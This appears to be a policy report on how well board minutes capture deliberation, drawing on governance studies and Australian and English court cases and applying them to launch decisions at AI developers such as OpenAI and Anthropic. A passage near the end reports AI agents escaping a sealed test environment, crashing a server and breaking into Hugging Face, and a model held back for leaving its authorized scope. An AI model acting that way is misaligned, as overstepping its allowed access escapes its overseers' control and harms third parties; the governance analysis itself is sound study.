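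Votes conceal much of what happened before them. When two of the boards discussed their annual budgets, both thought their chief executive wanted to spend far too much. One board demanded large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach count the first case as disagreement and the second as agreement. They could see what had happened only because the minutes were detailed.

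Another company had to replace a major strategic partner. The chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, chose one himself and then told the directors. They never voted on the choice, so anyone searching the minutes for the decision would have found only an update. Two meetings later, they approved the legal papers. If an AI developer's management decided to release a model and then informed the board, even perfect board minutes would contain no decision to release it.

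Near-verbatim minutes also leave out conversations outside the meeting. At one company, operating results became so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. Some directors eventually told him several times that he was not the right person for the job. He left for another post, and the company announced his departure as his own choice. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach based their account of this on short interviews with directors. They believe that most of a board's work happens in the boardroom, but they could not test that with the minutes they had.

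### When silence means that nobody objected

The Israeli figures support the explanation that minutes lack dissent because directors rarely dissent, not because it was left out. These minutes were long and uncensored, yet recorded almost no votes against the chief executive. Even excellent minutes would therefore probably show few or no such votes in a year at an ordinary company. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also note that older interview studies of large American companies described directors as reluctant to confront the chief executive.

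Suppose a secretary leaves out half of all disagreements and never invents one. If *p* is the share of decisions on which there was a disagreement, then:

> chance that a silent minute hides a disagreement = ½*p* ÷ (1 − ½*p*)

If boards depart from the chief executive's proposal on 2.5 per cent of decisions, then even with a secretary this selective, only about 1.3 per cent of silent minutes hide such a case. But if an inspector already knows that a launch was controversial, and thinks it as likely as not that a director objected, the chance that a silent minute hides an objection is 33 per cent. Silence about routine business therefore very probably means that no one objected, but this is much less certain for the few decisions an inspector would choose to examine.

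It is also stronger for votes than for discussion. Directors asked for more information or proposed changes far more often than they voted against management. In the Israeli data, a typical board did one or the other at most of its meetings. Minutes that record no questions over a whole year should therefore look odd to an inspector.

The Israeli minutes are also hard to treat as a neutral standard because directors presumably knew that the secretary was writing down what each of them said, and some may have spoken less freely. The study has no comparison group with shorter minutes, so it cannot show how often those directors would have disagreed if their meetings had been recorded in less detail.

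### From these groups to the board of an AI developer

FOMC members are specialists who make the same kind of decision eight times a year, with months of shared data and a large staff. A company board may consider a major AI release only occasionally, and many of its directors will know less about the technology than the managers proposing it. FOMC members worry mainly about their reputations, and their transcripts stay private for five years. Directors also worry about lawsuits, and a shareholder could obtain their minutes much sooner.

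Because of these differences, the size of the effects in the 1993 studies is a poor guide to how an AI developer's board would behave. Fear of a lawsuit could silence directors more than fear for their reputations silenced central bankers. It could also lead directors to ask more questions, since a record of diligent questions helps them in court. The direction of the discipline effect seems more likely to hold for directors, because a director who expects someone to read her remarks has a reason to study the board pack, whether she fears a lawsuit or damage to her reputation.

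The Israeli boards resemble ordinary company boards more closely. They usually had seven to ten members, were legally responsible for supervising the chief executive, and depended on management for proposals. But ministers appointed the directors, who were paid between $185 and $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. These directors had little money at stake in the company's success, unlike directors of an AI developer who hold its shares. The chief executive could not sit on the board, though he attended nearly every meeting. Open disagreement could be rarer still at a developer whose chief executive is also a director and a founder.

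None of the studies examined a decision to release a dangerous product against the advice of technical staff. They also measured what group members said to each other, whereas the most important warning about a model may come from a safety lead who is only invited to present. She could lose her job, and her position may be closer to that of the FOMC's newcomers than its veterans. If an AI developer began recording its board meetings, the 1993 results suggest she would present more numbers and new directors would ask her fewer questions about them.

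## When courts and inquiries tried to reconstruct a meeting

A court or public inquiry reconstructing a board meeting usually has to rely on the minutes, the memories of those who were there, and any other surviving papers. The minutes can mislead it by omitting something someone said or by recording something that did not happen.

A single email sent the same evening might prove that the minutes left out a discussion, because it would show that the discussion took place. It is harder to prove that the minutes record a discussion that never happened, since people rarely write down that a subject didn't come up, and the signed minutes are themselves evidence that it did.

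### The missing challenge at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank's board met in Perth in October 2016. AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator, had concerns about the bank and had sent it three statutory notices by November, according to a copy of The Guardian's live blog kept by News Sniffer, a website that tracks changes to news articles. The directors received a regular report on regulatory matters that covered money laundering, but the minutes do not record any director challenging management about it.

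Catherine Livingstone, one of the directors, became the bank's chair at the start of 2017. In November 2018 she gave evidence on oath to a royal commission into misconduct in banking and financial services, a public inquiry with some of the powers of a court. She said she had challenged management about the AUSTRAC notices at the October meeting. Money Management's *Former CBA executives not up to challenge* reported that management's response convinced her that it "couldn't or wouldn't" handle the problem, which persuaded her to take the chair.

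Rowena Orr, the barrister assisting the commission, asked why the minutes contained no record of such a significant exchange. She also reminded Livingstone that failing to keep proper minutes is an offence. Livingstone explained that "the minutes don't usually record verbatim what is discussed at the board meeting", according to Hastie's *No evidence to back CBA chair's claims*. Orr then turned to the December minutes, which did not mention any challenge to management over AUSTRAC either.

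Livingstone's explanation is true of almost all minutes, but it is incomplete, because a secretary can note in a dozen words that a director questioned management about money laundering without recording anything verbatim. In *Board papers and board minutes*, Murphy and Arora cite the 2011 Australian case *ASIC v Healey* for the rule that if a company keeps detailed minutes, a court may infer that a significant event missing from them did not occur. The strength of the inference depends on how significant the event was and how detailed the minutes are.

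The first of these factors counts against Livingstone, because by her own account the exchange changed her view of the whole management team. The second could help her. If the bank's minutes never recorded directors' challenges in those years, the absence of hers in October and December is weak evidence, and the December omission adds almost nothing to the October one. An inspector could test this by checking a year or two of the minutes for challenges by other directors.

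Livingstone may also have remembered the exchange correctly but misdated it. Malay Mail (2018) quotes her as saying that "to the best of my recollection" it was at the October meeting that she challenged management.

Two days after Livingstone's testimony, Andrew Mohl, another director, emailed some fellow directors and a few executives. He wrote that he did not recall her challenging management about the money-laundering reports at that meeting, or doubting its capacity to deal with the problem. He added that he had spoken to "several other directors and executives who have no such memory". The Australian Financial Review made the email public in 2020, and Livingstone told the newspaper that she stood by her evidence. Rogers, in *Tall Mohl tale plays at Livingstone*, guessed that the leak was part of a struggle over who would succeed her as chair. Even if he was right, the leaker's motives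 are no reason to doubt what Mohl wrote in 2018.

Mohl's email is still weaker evidence than it first appears. He wrote it two years after the meeting and not under oath, and not remembering a challenge is different from remembering that nobody made one. But if several people in the room could not recall the challenge, it was probably less dramatic than Livingstone's account suggests.

Both of them could have been telling the truth. When Orr pressed her, Livingstone said, "I assert again that I asked the question." A director may remember a question as a challenge when everyone else heard it as routine, and a secretary who heard it that way would have had little reason to record it. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the testimony, the email and the minutes.

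The bank appointed Peter Speed, a Sydney lawyer, to investigate the directors' differing recollections. According to Bednall's *Internal investigations of highly sensitive issues*, lawyers for people suing the bank in class actions tried to obtain Speed's report, and the bank claimed privilege. Bednall contrasts this with an investigation into allegations of sexual harassment by a former judge of Australia's High Court, which came to light in the same month. The court's investigator was not a lawyer, and nobody suggested that the report was privileged. Bednall would advise companies to do as the bank did. But this left outsiders with minutes that omitted the alleged exchange and a claim of privilege over the investigation into whether it took place.

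The royal commission's report made no finding about the minutes, so the dispute remained open. Sworn testimony supported one version, while the minutes and several people's lack of memory favoured the other. None of the published accounts mentions an email or note from October 2016 that supports either version.

Orr made more progress that day when she had a document. Livingstone agreed that the committee responsible for executive pay had known in 2016 about the bank's money-laundering problems and regulators' investigations. Orr produced a letter from the bank's risk officer telling the committee that no risk issues justified changing the bonuses for the year to June 2016. Livingstone conceded that this was inappropriate.

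Company secretaries and directors noticed the dispute over the October meeting. Bednall saw more companies recording debate and dissent, and more directors checking that draft minutes included their own challenges. Regulators were also asking for such evidence at the time.

The following week the commission asked Ken Henry, the chair of National Australia Bank, whether a board meeting had discussed a dispute with ASIC, the companies regulator, over fees for financial advice. The Conversation reported that after seeing the minutes, Henry could not say for sure but agreed it was "very probably the case" that the board had not. His answer settled the point for the hearing, but he had apparently inferred it from the minutes, so an inspector could not count it as a second source.

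### Star Entertainment and the burden of proof

In March 2026 an Australian court ruled on what the board of Star Entertainment, a casino company, had known and done about money laundering. ASIC had sued eleven of Star's executives and directors. Two executives admitted breaching their duties before the judgment. Justice Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had also breached theirs, but he dismissed the case against the seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026).

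The case was partly about Star's dealings with Suncity, a junket operator, which brought wealthy gamblers to casinos. It also concerned misleading letters to Star's bank about gamblers' use of payment cards. According to Furness, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the non-executive directors chose not to testify, so the judge had to rely on minutes, emails and other documents of the time to establish what the board knew, and some of what had happened remained unclear.

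The lack of a minuted decision damaged Bekier's defence. He sought the protection of the business judgment rule, which requires a business judgment, but nobody had formally asked the board to decide whether to continue dealing with Suncity, and the minutes recorded no such decision. Bekier testified, and The Nightly's *Court rules former Star Casino CEO Matt Bekier broke law* reports that the judge found his evidence impressive at first but at times "unconvincing, contradictory and on occasion highly improbable". *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court fined him $700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. Martin received a smaller fine and a longer disqualification.

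Justice Lee wrote that the same minutes "disclose little by way of sustained scrutiny" of management by the non-executive directors, in a passage quoted by Bright Law's *Liability of company directors in high-risk businesses*. This left him with a "sense of disquiet", but it did not make the directors liable. ASIC had to prove that a reasonable director who knew what they knew would have acted differently. The case was "not some freewheeling inquiry" into how well the board had performed, he wrote in a passage quoted by Johnson Winter Slattery (2026). The directors were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to bring serious risks to them, and neither had done so. Some warnings did reach the board, but in the appendices of board packs that ran to hundreds of pages.

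So gaps in the minutes hurt Bekier much more than they hurt the directors, because he needed to show that a decision had been taken, while ASIC had to prove that the directors' inaction was a breach. In the Boeing case, a similar gap helped the shareholders because the lawsuit was still at an early stage. Since these results depend on who has to prove what, and at which stage of a case, they are a poor guide for an inspector who only wants to know what probably happened.

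The judge mentioned one notable exception to the lack of scrutiny in the Star minutes, a request by a director named Sheppard to examine how the company assessed gamblers' credit. Because the secretary recorded this pointed request, the lack of others is more likely to mean that directors rarely made them. One example is weak evidence, but nobody reported making this kind of comparison for Commonwealth Bank.

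Martin was company secretary as well as general counsel and chief legal and risk officer, and she argued that she generally attended board meetings to take the minutes. The court held that she also had a duty to tell the board about serious legal risks. If an officer does not mention a risk at a meeting, even accurate minutes will omit it. Emails were better evidence of what the executives knew. The judge treated some messages forwarded with little more than "FYI" as enough to establish that the recipient knew their contents, or at least had an obligation to read them. The emails could not show what the directors would have said if anyone had told them about the risks.

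### The approval that James Hardie's directors denied

The directors of James Hardie, an Australian building-materials group, had to argue that their own minutes contained a false entry. Two of the group's subsidiaries had made asbestos products and faced compensation claims from injured people. On 15 February 2001 the board decided to separate the subsidiaries from the group and place them under a new foundation, which would pay the claims. The next day the company told the Australian stock exchange that the foundation had "sufficient funds to meet all legitimate compensation claims anticipated", but the funds were not sufficient.

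ASIC sued in 2007, alleging that seven non-executive directors had breached their duty of care by approving a draft of this announcement at the February meeting. According to the minutes, the chairman had tabled an announcement and the board had resolved to approve it and send it to the exchange. The directors replied that nobody had tabled a draft and that they had not approved one.

The High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Hellicar* (2012) contains a detailed history of both the announcement and the minutes:

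- At 7.24 am on the day of the meeting Greg Baxter, the executive responsible for corporate affairs, emailed a revised draft of the announcement to its author and wrote that this was the version he would take to the board.
- At 8.05 am a lawyer at Allens, the company's solicitors, sent the company secretary draft minutes of the meeting, complete with the resolution approving an announcement. The meeting began at 9.00.
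- On 21 March the company secretary, Peter Shafron, circulated a modified version to two executives. He or someone else had removed some resolutions, reordered others and added the rest of the meeting's business.
- At a meeting on 3 and 4 April the directors approved the minutes as a correct record, apparently without objection.

The secretary received the minutes for the company's minute book on 7 April, 51 days after the meeting, according to Dundas Lawyers. Australian law allows one month, so the trial judge held that the directors did not have to disprove the minutes, as they would have if the minutes had been on time. The minutes could still be used as ordinary evidence of what happened.

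Witnesses could not settle the matter. Eight people who had attended the meeting testified more than seven years later, and none claimed to remember anyone tabling a draft or the board approving one. The chairman and one of the two Allens lawyers at the meeting had died. Neither ASIC nor the directors called the other lawyer, David Robb, who had supervised the drafting of the minutes.

The minutes also contained mistakes. They listed the present value of the company's contribution to the foundation as $65 million, but the slides shown to the board listed it as $72 million. They named the wrong person in a power of attorney, misdated a shareholder's notice and put some events in the wrong order. Management had also changed the wording of the announcement after the meeting, and the directors thought it would not have done so if the board had approved a text.

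The trial judge found that the board had approved the draft. The New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed in 2010. It considered the reliability of the minutes "very much open to question" and thought ASIC's failure to call Robb weakened its case. In 2012 the High Court restored the trial judge's finding.

The High Court criticised the Court of Appeal for treating the minutes as only one circumstance among many. They were a formal record, made fairly close to the event and adopted by the board, and they recorded the approval directly. ASIC could therefore prove its case with them unless other evidence showed that they were false, and the directors' evidence did not. The wrong sum in one paragraph did not make the resolution recorded in another false. The lawyers had drafted the text in advance, but this mattered little because people had revised it after the meeting and the directors had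 then approved it.

The court also thought the later changes to the announcement were matters of wording, since both versions misled readers in the same ways. It pointed out that the chief financial officer had testified to working on amendments to a deed after the same meeting, although the minutes recorded that the board had resolved to execute it. If later changes meant that the board had not approved the announcement, as the directors argued, then it had not approved the deed either.

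The board's approval of the minutes in April is weak evidence of what happened at the meeting, because one director testified that he never read board minutes and the others who gave evidence said they had not read these carefully enough. The court's emphasis on the approval makes more sense as a way of holding directors responsible for what they sign. The court also noted that the directors' argument that the minutes were false might show they had failed to take reasonable steps to keep the company's records accurate.

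The better evidence came from outside the minutes. Baxter's email showed which draft he intended to take to the meeting. Allens had two copies of that draft with handwritten comments, and a company linked to a large shareholder had another. Two directors at the meeting were associated with this shareholder. Some directors suggested that the shareholder's copy had arrived after the meeting or by another route. The court found this improbable, partly because newer drafts soon replaced the 7.24 draft, and accepted that people had received their copies at the meeting. James Hardie had destroyed its earlier drafts, and the directors who testified did not keep their board papers. Without files held outside James Hardie, ASIC would have had much less evidence to support the minutes.

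These copies showed that the document was at the meeting, but they did not prove that the board approved it. The court relied mainly on the minutes for that, and the trial judge's findings about the board's habits show that the word "resolved" may describe an informal process. James Hardie's chairman did not put formal resolutions to a meeting. He summed up the position, and directors agreed by saying so or by remaining silent. The minutes of the asbestos item list 17 resolutions, and they could be legally correct even if nobody moved any of them in those words. Two directors had joined by telephone without a copy of the draft. They did not ask for one or abstain, so the trial judge found that they had also approved it.

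The minutes of the previous meeting, in January, have a different fault. They record that the directors "asked questions of management and advisers" and that the chairman saw some merit in the proposed foundation but wanted more work on its funding. They leave out that the board rejected the funding plan and required management to return with a proposal that would cover present and future claims. The minutes had been sanitized, which came to light only because of a long lawsuit about the next meeting.

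### Lawyers' minutes in the BHS case

In the High Court's *Wright v Chappell* (2024), an English judge was more sceptical of minutes that lawyers had drafted. The liquidators of BHS, a British department-store group that collapsed in 2016, had sued its former directors. The court compared the board minutes with the directors' own notes, emails and text messages, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. It gave little weight to the professional advice the directors had received, partly because the evidence suggested that they had not carefully considered or relied on it. It gave even less weight to minutes that outside lawyers had drafted for particular transactions.

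The law firm Cripps explains that the advice failed to protect the directors because it was based on misleading or incomplete information, the board had not properly discussed it, or both. Recording in the minutes that the directors had considered legal advice could not fix either problem.

This is consistent with James Hardie because the two courts were using minutes to answer different questions. The Australian court wanted to know whether a board had approved a document. Lawyers can draft that resolution in advance, and the text becomes true if the directors then approve the document. The English court also wanted to know how carefully directors had thought about advice. No lawyer can know that before the meeting, so a sentence about careful consideration is very weak evidence if somebody wrote it the day before. An inspector could reasonably trust a set of lawyers' minutes to show that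 a board approved a launch, while distrusting their claim that it weighed the risks.

### What the other evidence could settle

The most useful evidence in these cases came from people who wrote something down before there was a dispute. Baxter and the Allens lawyers had no reason to expect that judges would study his early-morning email or their notes on their copies of the draft. Recollections that witnesses gave two or seven years later were much less useful. Nobody reported a comparable document from Commonwealth Bank's October meeting, and the lack of one probably explains why the dispute stayed open better than anything about the witnesses does.

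Documents could show what somebody sent, received or brought to a meeting, and in James Hardie's case the minutes also recorded that the board had agreed. It was harder to recover how the directors had weighed the risk. An attachment to their February board paper warned that the company would be unable to give outsiders "any certainty" that the money would cover all future claims, but the announcement they approved said that the foundation "will have sufficient funds" to do so.

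The best evidence of how they got from one to the other is the testimony of a director, Michael Brown. He said he asked Peter Macdonald, the chief executive, whether the funds would be sufficient. Macdonald replied that the plan would not work unless the company could tell people there was enough money. Brown told him that this was not an answer and asked again, and Macdonald then assured him that there would be enough. On Brown's account, nobody else at the meeting qualified what Macdonald had said. The trial judge accepted that Brown had asked the question and received that assurance.

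## Where AI developers decide on launches and what records they must keep

The courts in the James Hardie case knew which meeting to reconstruct because the directors had met to make a decision. An AI developer's board, by contrast, may never vote on a launch, which here means releasing a model to outside users or putting it to wide use inside the company. The large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and who can approve a release. Under OpenAI's framework, executives make the final decision, and directors may only hear about it.

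### How a launch moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three of them closely: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for one of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

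OpenAI staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, how well the protections work, how much risk remains and any notable limitations of the information. The group can then recommend release, stronger safeguards or different release conditions, or ask for more evidence.

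The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or someone they designate, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. This person can also decide without the group, and appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A member who opposes a release can therefore argue against it but not block it, and depends on the decision-maker for reappointment.

The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand.

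The advisory group and the chief executive would therefore do most of the weighing of risks. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's "decision and reasoning", which could be more useful to an inspector than any board minute. But it does not promise to record disagreement within the group, or to keep an internal record of why the chief executive accepted or rejected a recommendation. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarize it. The people writing the published version will know that rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers will read it.

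Some releases never go through this process. An updated version of an existing model does so only in certain cases, such as when it is unexpectedly more capable or the change makes the earlier reports out of date. The advisory group settles doubtful cases. An inspector who asked only for the group's launch papers would miss the releases that somebody decided were not covered.

The framework addresses competition only when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but it must acknowledge this publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The framework imposes no similar duty when a rival's launch affects only the timing of a release, as it did with Model M.

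OpenAI has since added more reviews. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, which should produce more records, and earlier ones. However, the advisory group and the board's committee "may" be involved in these decisions, so staff below both of them could decide some reviews.

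It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who assess these risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Model M, decided below the board

Suppose the developer of Model M used a process like this one. The Capabilities Report mentions the two unfinished tests. One member of the advisory group asks for a two-week delay, the others disagree, and the group recommends release. The chief executive reads the recommendation, thinks about the rival's launch and approves the original date. The board's committee meets a week later, and its minute reads:

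> *Release of Model M.* The Committee received a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The Committee noted that the Chief Executive had approved the release.

This minute could be complete, because the directors heard about the choice only after the chief executive had made it, as happened at the Israeli company that replaced its strategic partner. To see how the risks were weighed, an inspector would need the advisory group's papers and anything the chief executive wrote when approving the release.

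### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, worked, apparently in the version before the one that took effect in February 2026. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. They could ask for comments from inside and outside the company. They then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

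The board and the trust had more say over the policy itself. The board approved changes to it, and Anthropic consulted the trust about them. Board minutes might therefore contain real deliberation about a policy change, but for a launch they might show only that the directors had received some reports.

Before a release went ahead, the trust was to receive the Safeguards Report together with the internal feedback and any external feedback. This could preserve disagreement better than most minutes do. If the executives passed on critical comments unedited, the trust's files would contain the objections in the critics' own words. But Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic sought feedback at its own discretion and had no standing group to challenge management. A file without criticism might therefore mean only that nobody had asked the critics.

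Version 3 of the policy removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with companies that weakened their commitments without clear justification. The explanation gives outsiders Anthropic's reasons for changing its rules, but they would need other records to learn how Anthropic applied those rules to a particular model.

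Google DeepMind gave outsiders much less detail about which bodies make decisions. The framework that Stelling and colleagues rated refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". These could be committees of directors, executives or technical staff, so an inspector would not know whose minutes to request.

### Scores for challenge and board oversight

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI first published their rating in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The table gives the governance scores most relevant here. Some of Google DeepMind's scores are ranges because the published discussion gives only a limit.

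| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 50% or more |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| All risk governance | 35% | 49% | 12% |

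Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for challenge. OpenAI received half marks because its advisory group can question management, but management can decide without the group. A company that adopted the best governance practice found among the 12 would score 75 per cent, so a lack of examples to copy does not fully explain the low scores.

OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75 per cent for reporting risks to senior management and the board. But the evidence given for OpenAI's score is that staff send reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is not part of the board. The score therefore does not show that OpenAI's directors see the reports.

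The rating also covers only what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. A company could score well on every line of the table without recording who objected to a launch.

### What California and the EU add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using models internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office.

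OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework provides for a report on each covered model with the results of its risk assessment, so regulators and the public should at least get a conclusion.

OpenAI also undertakes to document "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is especially useful. If OpenAI writes before a launch that the risk is acceptable as long as a certain safeguard works, an inspector can later check whether the safeguard worked and what the company did if it failed.

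The framework contains no promise to record disagreement. Someone can write a good justification for a decision and still leave out the best objection to it.

Fines for breaking a company's own framework may also discourage detailed promises, since a regulator can enforce each one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and advocates who consider OpenAI's recent restructuring a loss for the public, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It notes that the newer framework does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards.

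The promise to document the group's reasoning is missing from the newer framework too, so California might be unable to fine OpenAI for failing to keep that record, even though it would probably be the best evidence of how the company weighed a risk. OpenAI can reply that it has not abandoned the promise, because it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and refers readers to that document for details of how it governs deployment. It is uncertain whether such a reference makes the older promises enforceable.

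The EU Code also gives boards something to put in their minutes. A developer that signs it must make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Such a report would cover the whole risk management system, so it could describe the release procedure as sound without mentioning that an executive overruled the safety staff on one model.

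An internal audit could look for cases like that. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine release approvals, escalation and the power to override controls, and report directly to the board. They found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers went this far. Most covered specific abilities of a model or the company's information security.

The EU's rules also involve another OpenAI board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee the models' risks "for EU purposes", as OpenAI puts it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated person still makes the launch decision. The newer framework doesn't make clear whether the Irish directors must approve a launch or only oversee the system. A European official who obtained the Irish board's minutes might find an accurate record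 of a discussion about a decision that someone else had already made.

OpenAI promises a more formal record of changes to the newer framework than of model launches. Its legal staff oversee the changes, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. OpenAI then publishes the changes and their justifications within 30 days.

### The attorneys general's terms

In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The OpenAI nonprofit controls the corporation through its power to appoint and remove directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on certain terms, and Not For Private Gain goes through each of them.

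Under these terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures, including halting a release. This power is clearer than the "visibility" in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not updated to reflect the terms by September 2026. The committee is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution defining the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which launches need its approval.

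None of the terms described in the review requires minutes, reasons or a record of disagreement for a particular launch. The corporation must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but it had not published the first by September 2026. Its leaders must also meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff. These meetings may cover launches in detail, but nothing about their content is public.

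One term could even make the minutes less candid. It requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. If a director says that a two-week delay would lose the company customers and the secretary records it, the minutes become evidence that the board considered something it was not allowed to. A remark about a rival's launch is less clear-cut, because the launch could affect the mission as well as revenue. A cautious lawyer might still remove both remarks and add that the directors considered only the mission. That sentence could become as routine as British companies' recitals of section 172, and would hide the commercial pressure an inspector most wants to know about. There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, but the incentive is strong.

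Every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter also sits on the corporation's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and has the right to observe the corporation's board meetings. Directors could hear the commercial case for a launch at one meeting and discuss its safety at another. The minutes of the second meeting might then omit an argument that everyone there already knew.

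### What is public about real decisions

The most direct evidence about the committee comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit about OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the release, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

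Minutes of those meetings would probably include the two formal requests. The other delays would be harder to find, because the minutes might record only a request for more data and not the delay that followed. Someone who counted the decisions in such minutes would underestimate the committee's influence. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. Outsiders therefore cannot use Kolter's testimony to show that the minutes differ from what the committee discussed.

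Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back is also hard to interpret. Executives may have respected the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays that executives were willing to accept. Kolter chairs the committee, so he had some reason to present it as effective. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, it would depend heavily on what management chooses to send it.

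Decisions that staff make during testing may never reach the committee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed-off test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

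None of these was a launch decision, but together they mattered more than most launches. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, its June minutes would have the same gap as the Star board's, and the responders' messages would be a better source. The dates and the quoted advice became public only because the attack led to investigations.

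OpenAI's release of its Astra model raises a different problem with records. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company said Astra might have reached it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

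On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. AFP reported that the release began two days later. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI named Astra Critical before it had updated the framework, and was improvising safeguards that it should have specified in advance. OpenAI had paused some of its work on the model, so it did not simply ignore its rules. But without a written standard to check the model against, a reader needs to know who decided how much protection was enough and what the people who wanted more said. The announcement gives OpenAI's conclusion and describes its safeguards, but public announcements are unlikely to include internal objections.

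Even less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back, explaining in general terms that it sometimes needs more time to meet its safety standards. Neither account reveals who made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone argued for going ahead. Kolter had testified four months earlier, so this was not one of the two delays he described.

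Companies have more reason to publicize a model they held back than an objection they overruled. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that the company can stop a release, but an inspector would learn more about how it weighs risks from a model it released after someone had asked for a delay.

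## What evaluators and inspectors can see beyond the minutes

An outsider working inside OpenAI could ask who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra held back, and read what those people wrote before the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in autumn 2026 that they were giving outsiders inside access, on very different terms. Both programmes are mostly about how models behave, so an evaluator who wants to know how executives weighed a launch will have to use access designed for another purpose.

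### Evaluators and inspectors

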